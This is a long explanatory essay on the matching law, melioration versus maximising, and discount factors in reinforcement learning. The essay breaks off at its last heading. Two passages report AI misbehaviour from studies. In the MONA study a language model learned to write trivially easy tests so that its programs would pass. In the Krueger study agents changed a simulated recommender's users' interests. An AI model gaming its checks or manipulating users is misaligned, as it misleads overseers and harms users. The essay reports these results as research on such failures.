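Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, reached matching from the study of brains. They wanted to know what kind of change in the connections between neurons, called synapses, could produce it. Their answer was any change driven by the covariance between reward and neural activity. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. A synapse follows such a rule if, after each trial, it changes by

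ΔW = φ × R × (N − average N)

where W is the strength of the synapse, φ (phi) is the learning rate, R is the reward and N is the activity of a neuron. If the neuron was more active than usual and a reward followed, the synapse gets stronger.

For two options, it is easy to see why this leads to matching. Let N be 1 when the agent chooses option 1 and 0 otherwise. The covariance between reward and choice is then

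p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂)

This is the direct effect multiplied by p(1 − p), and it is zero when both options have the same return or when the agent uses only one. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, explains the idea using a covariance rule that compares each reward with the animal's expectation. Both options yield rewards at the expected rate only under matching, so the synapses stop changing only then.

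The details of the network make no difference to where learning stops. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* shows that they don't affect the general form of the path there either. For small learning rates, the average change in behaviour follows

dpᵢ/dt = η·pᵢ·(vᵢ − R)

where η (eta) is a positive learning rate and R is now the average reward. An option gains choices if it returns more than average and loses them if it returns less. Biologists know this as the replicator equation and use it to describe how the more successful types in a population spread. The structure of the network affects only η, the speed of learning. Two quite different networks can therefore learn at different speeds and end up with the same division of effort.

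A covariance rule needs an accurate estimate of the average it subtracts. If the estimate is too low, almost every reward strengthens the synapse, and behaviour can drift away from matching. The same form of rule appears in algorithms that adjust an artificial agent's action probabilities by comparing each reward with a recent average. Whether these algorithms produce matching depends on which actions they credit with the reward.

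### How far back the credit goes

The learner in the example could have found the indirect effect in its own experience. Suppose it chooses option 1 25% of the time. It earns 0.40 more on trials when it chooses option 1 than on trials when it chooses option 2. But on the trial after choosing option 1 it earns an average of 0.15, compared with 0.55 after option 2, which is 0.40 less. The two differences cancel, so a learner that counted both would stay at 25%.

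This works for any p. The direct effect is how much reward differs with the current choice, and in this task the indirect effect is exactly how much it differs with the previous choice. *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* gives the general result that synapses maximise reward if they respond to the sum of the covariances between reward and all past neural activity, but produce matching if they respond only to the covariance between reward and current activity.

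*Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) had already described the range between matching and maximising. It uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for training a policy directly. After each trial, the algorithm calculates how unexpected the choice was, which is 1 − p if the agent chose option 1 and −p if it chose option 2, where p is the probability of choosing option 1. It adds up these numbers over recent trials, giving older ones less weight, and multiplies the sum by the latest reward to get the update. If a reward comes after the agent has chosen option 1 more often than expected, option 1 becomes more likely.

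If the weight of each past choice falls by a factor β per trial (a different β from the soft-max setting), then β = 0 credits only the latest choice and produces matching. As β approaches 1, the agent credits choices further and further back and approaches maximising. In Sakai and Fukai's task, the resting point is where the direct effect plus β times the indirect effect equals zero:

| Weight on the previous choice, β | Share of choices to option 1 | Average reward |
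|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.449 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.45 |

A β of 0.5 recovers almost 90% of the loss here, but only because the effect of a choice lasts a single trial. If an action affected rewards 50 trials later, the same β would give it almost no credit for them. Seung left open the general question of how behaviour deviates from matching at intermediate horizons.

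Looking further back makes the update noisier, because every extra choice the agent credits adds noise whether or not it affected the reward. An agent with a short horizon learns quickly but may settle on the wrong policy, while one with a long horizon settles on roughly the right policy but needs many more trials. If the odds keep changing, the agent with the long horizon may never catch up. Seung therefore treats matching as an approximation to maximising that can be worth using when data are scarce or the task is unstable. This is a reasonable defence where matching loses little reward, as with baited sources. It is much weaker in the task above, where a slow learner only has to beat 0.25.

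### A game between successive selves

In *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) ask whether a rational agent could ever choose to match. They treat one agent as a long sequence of selves, each of which makes one choice and collects one reward. Each self knows the rules of the task but not what earlier selves chose, and it doesn't care what later selves earn.

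Suppose every self in Sakai and Fukai's task chooses option 1 with probability 25%. Each gets 0.45 on average, but any one of them could get 0.75 by choosing option 1 with certainty. Doing so would lower the next self's reward, but the self making the choice ignores that loss. Since they all reason alike, they all choose option 1 more often, until both options yield 0.25 and no self can gain by changing. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Every option in use must yield the same reward at such an equilibrium, because otherwise some self would switch, so these equilibria satisfy the matching law.

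This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. Unlike in the usual version, the players here are the same agent at different times.

The paper's main example is Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec's model of addiction, shown here with illustrative numbers rather than measurements. If p is the share of days on which someone takes a drug, the drug gives 0.9 − 0.7p units of pleasure and other activities give 0.5 − 0.2p, so more frequent use makes both less enjoyable. The selves reach equilibrium at p = 80%, where each day brings 0.34 units. The best share is 20%, which brings an average of 0.52 units a day, and even abstinence brings 0.50. Abstinence trivially satisfies the matching law, but it isn't an equilibrium, because the first day of drug use would bring 0.9.

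The equilibrium account is stricter than the matching law. It rules out always choosing one option when the other would give more reward, as abstinence would here. It also predicts that each choice is independent of the last, as if the agent tossed a weighted coin. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that animals and people who match usually fit this stricter account.

They also work out what happens when the selves are less limited. If the selves care about all future rewards but still can't remember anything, the best fixed probability becomes an equilibrium. In Sakai and Fukai's task, that probability is 25% and earns an average of 0.45. If the selves also know the relevant past choices, the best behaviour is generally a repeating sequence, and in this task alternation earns 0.60.

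One suggested explanation for matching is that people can't work out how their choices affect later rewards. It doesn't assume that they literally forget their last choice or care nothing about the future. In one human experiment, rewards depended on the previous 40 choices between two options. There are about a trillion possible sequences of 40 such choices, so nobody could learn the reward for each one. When experimenters told people how their choices affected later rewards, they chose in ways that brought them closer to the maximum reward, which fits this explanation.

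### What memory fixes

An agent that remembers its last choice faces an easier version of Sakai and Fukai's task. After choosing option 1, it would get 0 for repeating it and 0.2 for switching, so it should switch to option 2. After choosing option 2, it would get 0.4 for repeating it and 1 for switching, so it should switch back. These four rewards don't depend on how often the agent chooses each option, so it has no indirect effect to ignore. It will alternate and receive an average reward of 0.60 per choice even if it considers only the next reward.

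Sakai and Fukai prove a general version of this. They call the agent's state correct if the state and the current choice alone determine the probabilities of the next reward and the next state. With a correct state, a rule that ignores the influence of past choices can still reach the highest possible average reward, unless it gets stuck at a local optimum. The rule must also learn which states are worth reaching, which their actor-critic does by estimating a value for each state.

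In a second task, the reward depends on the current choice and the previous two. An agent can earn at most 0.90, by repeating the choices 1, 1, 2, 2. The limit is about 0.77 for an agent that remembers only one previous choice and about 0.64 for one with no memory. The actor-critic reached 0.90 when its state included both previous choices. When its state included only one or neither, it earned less than the limit for an agent with that much memory.

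Finding the correct state is the hard part, because the agent doesn't know in advance which parts of its history matter. Sakai and Fukai suggest that this difficulty may be why matching is so common in animals, and that partly wrong states may explain why many animals only come close to matching.

### A test for machine learners

Memory isn't always enough for an agent to maximise its rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −0.5, but defecting gives the higher immediate reward whatever the agent did before. Remembering the last step doesn't change that, so to favour cooperation the agent must also give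 the next reward more than half the weight it gives the current one.

The agents had a discount factor of zero, so they were supposed to ignore the next reward and defect. The experiment tested whether a designer can rely on that setting to make agents ignore future rewards. An agent that ignores them has no reason to change its surroundings to make later tasks easier, for example by making a user's tastes more predictable.

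Ordinary REINFORCE almost always defected, as the theory predicts. Q-learning, which chose at random 10% of the time, kept cooperating on about 80–90% of steps in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats its last action tries cooperation mainly after cooperating, when rewards are high, and defection mainly after defecting, when they are low. Its estimates therefore mix up the effects of the current and previous actions, which can make cooperation look as good as defection. Sakai and Fukai's analysis of agents without memory assumes independent choices, but these were correlated. The five runs show that this can happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

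Cooperation also appeared when the researchers added a second, slower layer of learning. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and copies of the top 20% periodically replace the bottom 20%. Each agent still learned with a discount factor of zero, but large populations often ended up cooperating. With a different outer algorithm, which rewarded agents for their total over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. The outer algorithm could respond to the indirect effect even though the inner one couldn't. Something similar could happen whenever engineers train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best long-run score.

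Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's cooperation benefited another. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests more. The agents were small networks in artificial settings, so the size of the effect in real recommenders is unknown.

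### Do the proofs apply to deep networks?

Sakai and Fukai's proof assumes that the agent acts in separate time steps, has a fixed list of options and a finite number of states, and receives a single number as its reward. A deep network can meet all of these conditions. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent can adjust its choice probabilities in each state independently. With S states and N options, this takes at least S × (N − 1) adjustable parameters.

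A language model can't meet that requirement. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token texts, about a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The network has to use the same parameters for many situations, so a change that improves its choices in one may make them worse in another. Training can then stop even though the returns in each situation are unequal. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a large network to match exactly. But leaving out the indirect effect can still lead training to behaviour that doesn't maximise reward, however many parameters the network has, because the error comes from what the update measures.

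The proofs also describe the point at which learning converges, but engineers often stop training earlier. By then, even a network with enough memory to represent the correct state may not have learned which past actions matter, so it may still match rewards instead of maximising them.

Whether a language model's training accounts for later effects depends largely on where an episode ends. Within one answer, it accounts for an early token's effect on the final score, because that score is commonly used to adjust the probability of every token. The usual update doesn't account for an answer's effect on the rewards available in a later, separate conversation. A language model could therefore come close to maximising reward within each answer and still ignore how its answers affect one another.

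No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether deep networks obey the matching law. The closest experiment with language models is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that deliberately removes the indirect effect. The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The model first wrote tests for a program and earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing those tests.

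With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA trains each step only on that step's reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

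In the first step, the direct effect is the reward for the tests, and the indirect effect is that easy tests make the second reward easier to get. Ordinary training counted both effects. MONA left out the indirect effect, which the designers didn't want in this case, so the model had no incentive to make the tests easy. The experiment shows that the indirect effect can determine what a language model learns. It doesn't test matching, because the model didn't choose repeatedly between sources of reward, and the overseer's judgement also changed what the model was trained on.

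The overseer's judgement of a step must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. When Farquhar and colleagues let it depend on outcomes, the unwanted strategies could return even though each step was still trained separately. The judgement had brought information about later rewards back into training, as Krueger and colleagues' outer algorithm did.

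## Are matching and maximising rival accounts of the same behaviour?

An agent that ignores how its choices change later rewards will settle on matching, but an animal or person may match for other reasons. Herrnstein saw matching as evidence that choice follows a different principle from maximising. His critics thought that animals and people try to get as much reward as they can, and that matching is often a good way to do so. Much of the data fits both views, so the argument depends on a few tasks in which the two views predict different choices.

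### Herrnstein's case

Rational choice theory, the standard account in economics, holds that people choose whatever brings them the most utility, which roughly means whatever they value most. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein accepted this as a theory of how people should choose but not as a description of how they do. One of his complaints was that the theory is very hard to refute, because theorists can't observe utility directly and so infer it from choices. If someone smokes heavily, a theorist can always conclude that this person values smoking more than health.

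He used a tennis example to show how melioration differs from maximising. A player whose opponent has come to the net can hit a lob over the opponent's head or a passing shot to one side. Both work better as a surprise, but surprise matters more for the lob. Suppose a lob wins the point 90% of the time when it is a complete surprise and 10% when the opponent fully expects it. For a passing shot, the figures are 40% and 30%. If the player lobs on a share p of shots, and the opponent's expectations follow that share, the chances of winning the point are

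lob: 0.9 − 0.8p

passing shot: 0.3 + 0.1p

Almost everyone who engaged with Herrnstein's tennis puzzle said they would use whichever shot was working better and switch when the other overtook it. This strategy is called melioration, and it settles at 67% lobs, where each shot wins 37% of the time. The player would win the most points, 44%, by lobbing 39% of the time. At that rate a lob wins 59% of the time and a passing shot 34%, so the player has to keep hitting the weaker shot to keep the lob surprising.

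People's answers about imaginary tennis are weak evidence of how they behave, but Herrnstein also had evidence from pigeons. In one experiment, pigeons chose between an option that paid at a steady rate for as long as they worked at it and an option that was baited. A bird gets the most food by working mainly at the steady option and checking the baited one occasionally. Two pigeons started out close to this pattern because of an earlier stage of the experiment. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted from it to matching, which reduced their food by more than a third. In the experiment as a whole, the pigeons earned less than they would have by choosing at random.

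A simplified version shows why matching does badly here. Suppose the steady option gives a reward on 20% of choices and the baited one has a 10% chance of filling on each trial. An agent that chooses with fixed probabilities matches when it chooses the baited source 44% of the time, because each choice there then also returns 0.2 rewards on average. It gets 0.2 rewards per trial, the same as if the baited source didn't exist. If it chose the baited source only 14% of the time, it would get 0.234.

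### The maximisers' reply

*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* sets out the common reply that strict matching appears consistently only in tasks where it is optimal or close to it, mainly those with two baited sources. Even in those tasks, strict matching often depends on experimenters delaying rewards after each switch, because animals otherwise tend to switch too often and so undermatch.

Matching was far from optimal for the pigeons with one steady and one baited option, which is a problem for this reply. But Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) acknowledge in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* that the animal results do not all agree. In one related experiment, pigeons visited one option too often to maximise their food but not often enough to match.

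Defenders of rational choice also told Herrnstein that such tasks were too complicated to reveal people's tendency to maximise. He answered that few everyday decisions are simpler, so a tendency that disappears in these tasks must be fragile. This is a fair point about how well the theory predicts behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether people fail to maximise because they follow another principle or because they can't find the maximum.

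### The Harvard game

In the Harvard game, one option always pays more on the current choice, but choosing it lowers later payments from both options. In the 2013 version by Sims, Neth and colleagues, in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, each choice paid either 2 cents or nothing. If n is how many of the last ten choices went to the long-term option, the chances of payment were

long-term option: (2/3) × n/10

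short-term option: 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10

Choosing the long-term option gives up an average of 1/3 of a payment now, but it raises the chance of payment by 1/15 on each of the next ten choices, which adds up to 2/3 of a payment. It is therefore the better choice on every trial except the last few. Over 800 trials, always choosing it would earn an average of $10.67, compared with $5.33 for always choosing the short-term option.

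The game tests melioration more than the matching law, because anyone who chooses only one option obeys the matching law trivially. A meliorator should choose only the short-term option, because it yields more per choice at every value of n.

Sims and colleagues tested twelve undergraduates. The participants knew they could win between about $5 and $11, but they didn't know how the payments worked. On average, they chose the long-term option on 46.4% of trials and earned $7.72, slightly less than the $8 or so they could have expected from flipping a coin. Seven clearly favoured the short-term option, and three clearly favoured the long-term one. The group did not improve significantly with practice, though at least two people did.

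Most of these players failed to maximise, but they didn't always meliorate either. Even the lowest earner made $6.42, over a dollar more than constant melioration would have earned on average.

### What moves people from one to the other

By 1993, Herrnstein and his colleagues had conceded that melioration, as they had formulated it, was inadequate as a general theory of human choice. People skip lunch to enjoy dinner more and avoid drugs for fear of addiction, so they take some indirect effects of their choices into account. The researchers asked how much weight people give these effects, and called this weight μ (mu). It is 0 for a meliorator and 1 for a maximiser.

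In most of their experiments, volunteers operated a "money machine" on a computer, choosing which of two hoppers would drop the next coin. Past choices affected either the value of the coins or how long they took to fall. The researchers scored each person's behaviour on a scale where 1 meant exact melioration, and on a similar scale for maximising.

People came closer to maximising when the effects of their choices were easier to notice. In the first experiment, with 64 people, payments depended on either the last 6 choices or the last 20. The average maximising score was 0.81 with the shorter history and 0.67 with the longer one. In another experiment, payments depended on the last 10 choices, and one option always had the same immediate advantage over the other. The average melioration score was 0.31 when the options differed in coin value and 0.78 when they differed in delay. People could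 read the values on the screen but had to estimate the delays, which may explain much of the difference.

The researchers also tested whether people meliorate because they are impatient. In one condition, each coin that dropped was a loss, so players did best by making coins fall as slowly as possible overall. Because of the indirect effect, they could do this by repeatedly choosing the faster coin, so impatience would help them. Players did slightly better in this condition than when earning coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Impatience may have contributed, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

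The last experiment gave three groups of 12 people different instructions for the delay version. The group given no hint chose the short-term option on 86% of trials in the last third of the session. The group given a vague hint that repeated choices might affect the speed of payment chose it on 73%. The third group was told which option would speed up both payoffs if chosen repeatedly and which would slow them down. They chose the short-term option on 40% of trials, but only three of the 12 came close to maximising.

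This last result is the best evidence in these experiments that people meliorate even when they know about the indirect effect. But some players said they didn't fully believe the hint, or that the results of their choices had led them to doubt it. Even players who believed it learned only the direction of the effect, and still had to work out whether the later gain was large enough to justify the longer wait now.

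### Can melioration be rational?

Sims and colleagues asked what a player in their game could reasonably have believed. The experimenter knows how payments depend on past choices, but the player has to discover that past choices matter at all, how many of them matter, and which sequences are equivalent. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices between two options, but these reduce to 11 situations because only the number of long-term choices matters.

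The researchers built a Bayesian learner, a program that assigns probabilities to many possible payment rules and raises the probability of those that best predict the observed rewards. It initially gave equal probability to every history length from zero to ten choices. The researchers then gave it each person's actual choices and rewards.

For roughly the first 200 trials, the learner favoured the simplest explanation, that past choices made no difference. On that assumption, the short-term option is clearly better, because a player who splits choices evenly sees it rewarded about 67% of the time and the long-term option about 33%. After 400 trials, constant melioration still looked like the best long-term policy on the evidence that about half of the players had seen. Players whose evidence favoured the long-term option more strongly also chose it more over the next 100 trials. For most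 of the experiment, this correlation was between 0.5 and 0.9.

The players had produced this evidence through their own choices, so perhaps they had just explored badly. To check this, the researchers let the learner make its own choices, and it also came to favour the short-term option. When it chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 trials to learn that the long-term option was better, which would take a person about 24 hours in the laboratory. Choosing the long-term option 75% of the time didn't solve the problem, because the occasional short-term choice was then rewarded even more often.

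Longer runs of the same choice helped the learner. If it repeated its previous choice 75% of the time, it could learn the payment rule in roughly as many trials as the players had. Making payments depend on five past choices instead of ten sped up learning about a hundredfold. This fits a 1993 finding that people maximise more when the relevant history is shorter.

The simulations are a strong reason not to treat the Harvard game as proof of irrationality, because a learner with no bias towards immediate reward can still meliorate. They don't show that people reason like this learner, and Sims and colleagues don't claim that they do. The result also depends on the learner's starting assumptions, which didn't favour the possibility that a simple count of choices mattered. Someone who guessed this would learn faster. The researchers also didn't establish the best way to explore, because it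 was too hard to compute. A perfectly rational player might deliberately try long runs of each option.

Lack of experience also seems a weaker explanation for the behaviour of Herrnstein's pigeons than for that of Sims and colleagues' players. The pigeons kept moving towards matching over weeks of daily sessions, while the players had about 45 minutes. But the pigeons faced a different task, which Sims and colleagues did not simulate.

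### Monkeys that gave up water

*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* also describes an experiment in which proportional choice was not optimal. Two monkeys chose between two targets that both gave water. One target gave more on average, by a ratio of 3:1 or 1.5:1, and the richer target changed without warning every 7 to 17 trials.

Once the monkeys had adjusted to a change, their choices closely followed these ratios. At 3:1, proportional choice means choosing the richer target 75% of the time, and the two monkeys chose it 73.5% and 71.9% of the time. At 1.5:1, it means 60%, and they chose it 60.0% and 61.6% of the time. A simple learning model that the researchers tuned to collect as much water as possible chose the richer target more often, 85.7% of the time at 3:1 and 67.2% at 1.5:1.

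The researchers scored performance on a scale where random choice gets 50% and an agent that always knows which target is richer gets 100%. The monkeys scored 59.4% and the model 68.6%. This scale makes the gap between them look larger than it was, because random choice already collects three quarters of the maximum water. The monkeys collected only about 5 or 6% less water than the model.

The behaviour that the paper calls matching is closer to probability matching. An animal that chooses the richer target 75% of the time at 3:1 gets about 90% of its water there, so the two targets do not return the same amount per choice. The monkeys' choices also had no effect on later amounts. A meliorator would therefore have moved towards the richer target, as a maximiser would. The experiment shows that the monkeys weren't perfect maximisers, but it does not support Herrnstein's alternative.

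The paper's explanation is that the monkeys could not compare values sharply enough. When one target seemed slightly better, the tuned model almost always chose it, while the monkeys often chose the other. In a simulation with idealised neurons, a comparison as sharp as the model's needed at least 6,651 neurons, and one like the monkeys' needed only 77. The monkeys may have got less water in exchange for a computation that needs far fewer neurons, although these counts are estimates from a simulation, not from recordings in the monkeys' brains.

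### Undermatching in a changing world

An animal undermatches when it chooses the poorer option more often than the matching law predicts. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* argues that this can help when reward rates keep changing, even though it looks like a worse failure than matching. In the baited task described earlier, two monkeys tended to collect a larger share of the available rewards when they undermatched more, though the correlation was statistically significant in only one of them.

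The paper suggests that the monkeys averaged their rewards over several timescales. An average over a few trials responds quickly to a change but varies a lot by chance, while an average over a thousand trials is steady but out of date. The two targets gave about equal rewards in the long run, so the slow average pulls choices towards 50:50. Suppose 80% of recent rewards came from the green target, compared with 50% in the long run. A monkey that gives the slow average a weight of 30% will choose green 71% of the time rather than 80%, which is undermatching.

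In simulations of the task, giving the slow average a moderate weight earned the most reward. The monkeys also seemed to learn over long periods, since their colour preferences were related to imbalances in reward between the two colours in earlier sessions. There is less evidence that they had tuned the weight to suit the task. The weight drifted over months even though the reward rates changed about equally often throughout, and it was lower after longer breaks between sessions.

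*Bayesian deterministic decision making* describes a simulated learner that undermatches even though it always picks the option it currently thinks is better. The learner assumes that the odds keep changing. Each choice is an attempt to get the next reward, but over many trials the choices look like a loose division between the two options. The overall shares therefore don't show whether an animal is trying to divide its choices or keeps changing its mind about which option is better.

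### Matching as a cheap approximation

*Matching provides efficient decisions*, a 2024 preprint, uses simulations to estimate how much an agent loses by matching instead of searching for the maximum. The matching agent first tries the sources and then divides its effort in proportion to the reward from each. With two to ten baited sources, it collected 86.7% of the possible gain on average after evaluating the sources once. A maximising algorithm needed 29 evaluations to equal that. An agent that put all its effort into the source that looked best collected 54.1%.

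Matching does well here because extra effort at an option brings diminishing returns. Suppose a share e of the agent's effort returns √e at one option and half as much at another. With an even split, the first option brings in twice as much as the second, so the agent matches its effort to those returns and moves to a 67:33 split. This earns about 99% of the maximum. If the agent repeats the process, it approaches 80:20, the best possible split.

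The comparison with 29 evaluations probably makes maximising look harder than it needs to be. The maximiser was a general-purpose optimisation routine, and one that used knowledge of how baited sources behave might need far fewer evaluations. Each evaluation of the baited sources also covered 400 units of time, so the matching agent had much evidence before it divided its effort. It would not have done as well after a single visit to each source.

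In the preprint's broader simulations of 9,000 situations, one round of matching earned about 90% of the maximum. But effort at one option never changed the returns from another, so the simulations exclude tasks like the Harvard game. An even split in that game earns 75% of the maximum. One round of matching would lower this to 67%, a second to 58%, and further rounds towards 50%. How closely matching approximates maximising therefore depends on the task, and an agent that relies on matching needs a way to detect when it fails.

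### When the accounts are compatible

Matching and maximising predict much the same choices at fixed odds or with two baited sources, so those choices do not show which account is right.

The accounts may also describe different things, since maximising can be a learner's goal while melioration describes how its choices change. Sims and colleagues' simulated learner aimed to earn as much as possible and still meliorated. Engineers also design training algorithms to increase total reward, but when these algorithms credit each reward only to the latest choice, the resulting policies can match.

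If matching is a low-effort approximation to maximising, agents should move closer to maximising when maximising becomes easier or when matching loses them more reward. The experiments from 1993 support the first prediction, because people maximised more when the relevant history was shorter or when they received a strong hint. Herrnstein's pigeons are evidence against the second, since they kept matching even though it lost them more than a third of their food.

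The accounts conflict if an agent understands how its choices affect later rewards, wants the larger total, has had enough practice, and still follows current returns. None of the experiments described here clearly meets all of these conditions, though the group with the strong hint comes closest.

### Which tasks can tell them apart

A task can separate the accounts by choice shares only if choices change later returns and the resulting indirect effect doesn't cancel out at the matching point. The table compares a meliorator with the best agent that chooses with fixed probabilities:

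| Task | Meliorator's choices | Best choices | Reward lost by meliorating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds of 70% and 30% | 100% better option | 100% better option | None |
| Two baited sources, filling at 30% and 10% | 21% poorer source | 21% poorer source | None |
| Steady option paying 20%, baited source filling at 10% | 44% baited source | 14% baited source | 15% |
| Tennis example | 67% lobs | 39% lobs | 16% |
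| Harvard game | 0% long-term option | 100% long-term option | 50% |

With two baited sources, an experimenter can learn more from the order of an agent's choices than from the share that goes to each source. An agent that times its visits to the poorer source makes almost the same share of its choices there as one that visits at random, so the two are hard to tell apart from totals alone.

The Harvard game can distinguish a meliorator from a maximiser who knows the rules, but not from one who is still learning them. An experimenter could address this by making people choose each option in long runs before letting them choose freely. Maximisers who had only lacked evidence should then favour the long-term option, while meliorators should go back to the short-term option, which always gives a larger reward on the next choice.

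Artificial agents make this test easier, because an experimenter can train them for millions of trials and include in their input how many of their last ten choices were long-term. The experimenter also needs to know the discount factor, γ. Choosing the long-term option gives up 1/3 of a payment now for an extra 1/15 of a payment on each of the next ten trials, which is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.87. Below that, a perfect maximiser would choose the short-term option every time, as a meliorator would.

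## How does discounting decide which reward an agent works for?

Engineers usually pick the discount factor, γ, before training. Its effect on an agent's choices depends on whether the agent chooses once or repeatedly, and on where an episode ends.

### One choice or many

Suppose an agent can have 1 point after one step or 3 points after ten. The larger reward comes nine steps later, so the agent should wait for it if

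3γ⁹ > 1, which means γ > (1/3)^(1/9) ≈ 0.885

Discounted back to the time the smaller reward arrives, the larger reward is worth 1.16 points at γ = 0.9 and 0.40 at γ = 0.8. For a given γ, only the gap between the two delays affects the ranking. Adding 100 steps to both delays shrinks both values by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

The answer changes if the agent can start again after each reward. Taking the small reward every time is worth 1/(1 − γ), and taking the large one every time is worth 3γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). The small reward wins if

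1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ > 3γ⁹

Each of the ten terms on the left is at least γ⁹, so their sum is at least 10γ⁹. The small reward is therefore the better choice at every γ. It earns 1 point per step, against 0.3 for the large one. An agent that did not discount at all would also keep taking the small reward, so this choice doesn't show that an agent is impatient.

In other repeated choices, γ does matter. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that chooses between a printer loop and a mail loop each time it returns to its starting point. The printer loop takes five steps and gives 5 points at the end. The mail loop takes ten steps and gives 20. (The paper's text puts the mail reward at 10, but its averages and threshold require 20.) Mail earns 2 points per step and printing earns 1. With discounting, the two loops are worth

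printer: 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

mail: 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

The two discounted returns are equal when γ⁵ = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.803. Below that, an agent that maximises its discounted return prints forever and earns half of what it could. If it made the choice only once, it would switch to mail at a γ of about 0.758. The threshold is higher when the choice repeats because an agent that finishes sooner also starts the next loop sooner.

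### The effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead matter to the agent:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps of delay | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

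Rewards beyond the horizon still count. When γ is close to 1, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it, and a large enough reward can outweigh nearer ones however distant it is. At γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. The horizon is measured in steps rather than seconds, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of 100 steps, or ten seconds. If engineers make it act twice as often without changing γ, its horizon falls to five seconds.

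Setting γ as close to 1 as possible makes learning slower. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) trained Q-learning agents on a small navigation task where the best discounted policy had the highest average reward only if γ was at least about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ learned worse policies, and agents with a much higher γ took longer to learn. They also cite many results in which the error, or the amount of experience needed, grows with 1/(1 − γ).

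The minimum safe value of γ, which Dewanto and Gallagher call the critical discount factor, depends on the task. It is 0.803 for the printer and mail loops. No value below 1 is safe for every task, because the better reward could always be further away. If the 3 points in the one-off choice came after 1,000 steps instead of ten, γ would have to exceed 0.9989. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the critical value is hard to find even for someone who knows exactly how the task works, and a learning agent doesn't know that.

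### When no policy is best

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. It applies to tasks with no natural end (continuing tasks) when the agent has to share parameters between states (function approximation), as a language model does.

In a continuing task, a policy is usually considered optimal if its discounted return from every starting state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. With function approximation, the agent often can't represent that policy. Naik and colleagues argue that there is then usually no best policy among those it can represent, because one does better from some states and another from others.

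A small example shows the problem. An agent moves back and forth between room A and room B, one step in each, whatever it does. It can't tell the rooms apart, so it has to press the same button in both. The red button gives 2 points in room A and nothing in room B. The blue button gives nothing in room A and 3 points in room B. With γ = 0.5, the discounted returns are:

| | Starting in room A | Starting in room B | Average reward per step |
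|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Always blue | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.5 |

Red is better from room A and blue is better from room B, so neither is optimal by the usual definition. Choosing between the buttons at random doesn't help, because any mixture does worse than always choosing red from room A and always choosing blue from room B.

To rank the policies, someone has to decide how much each starting state counts. Naik and colleagues reject weighting by where the agent actually started, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again. They consider it more natural to weight each state by the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run. But then the discount factor drops out. An agent that starts from a typical moment of its own life expects the average reward, r̄, on every later step, so its expected discounted return is

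r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

The policy with the highest average reward ranks first whatever γ is. In the two rooms, red averages 2.00 across the starting points and blue averages 3.00, each exactly double its reward per step. Naik and colleagues conclude that researchers should maximise average reward directly in continuing tasks. This objective gives every policy a single number, so there is always a best one among those the agent can represent.

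Ordinary discounted algorithms don't necessarily maximise average reward. Q-learning compares the actions available in the agent's current state and ignores how the choice affects which states the agent will spend its time in. At the starting point, the only state where the agent has a choice, the printer loop has a discounted value of 3.05 and the mail loop 3.01 when γ = 0.8, so the agent prints. Averaged over all the states in each loop, the discounted value is 5 for printing and 10 for mail. The agent therefore gets half the average reward it could have had, because the values at the starting point differ by about 1%.

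### The case for keeping the discount

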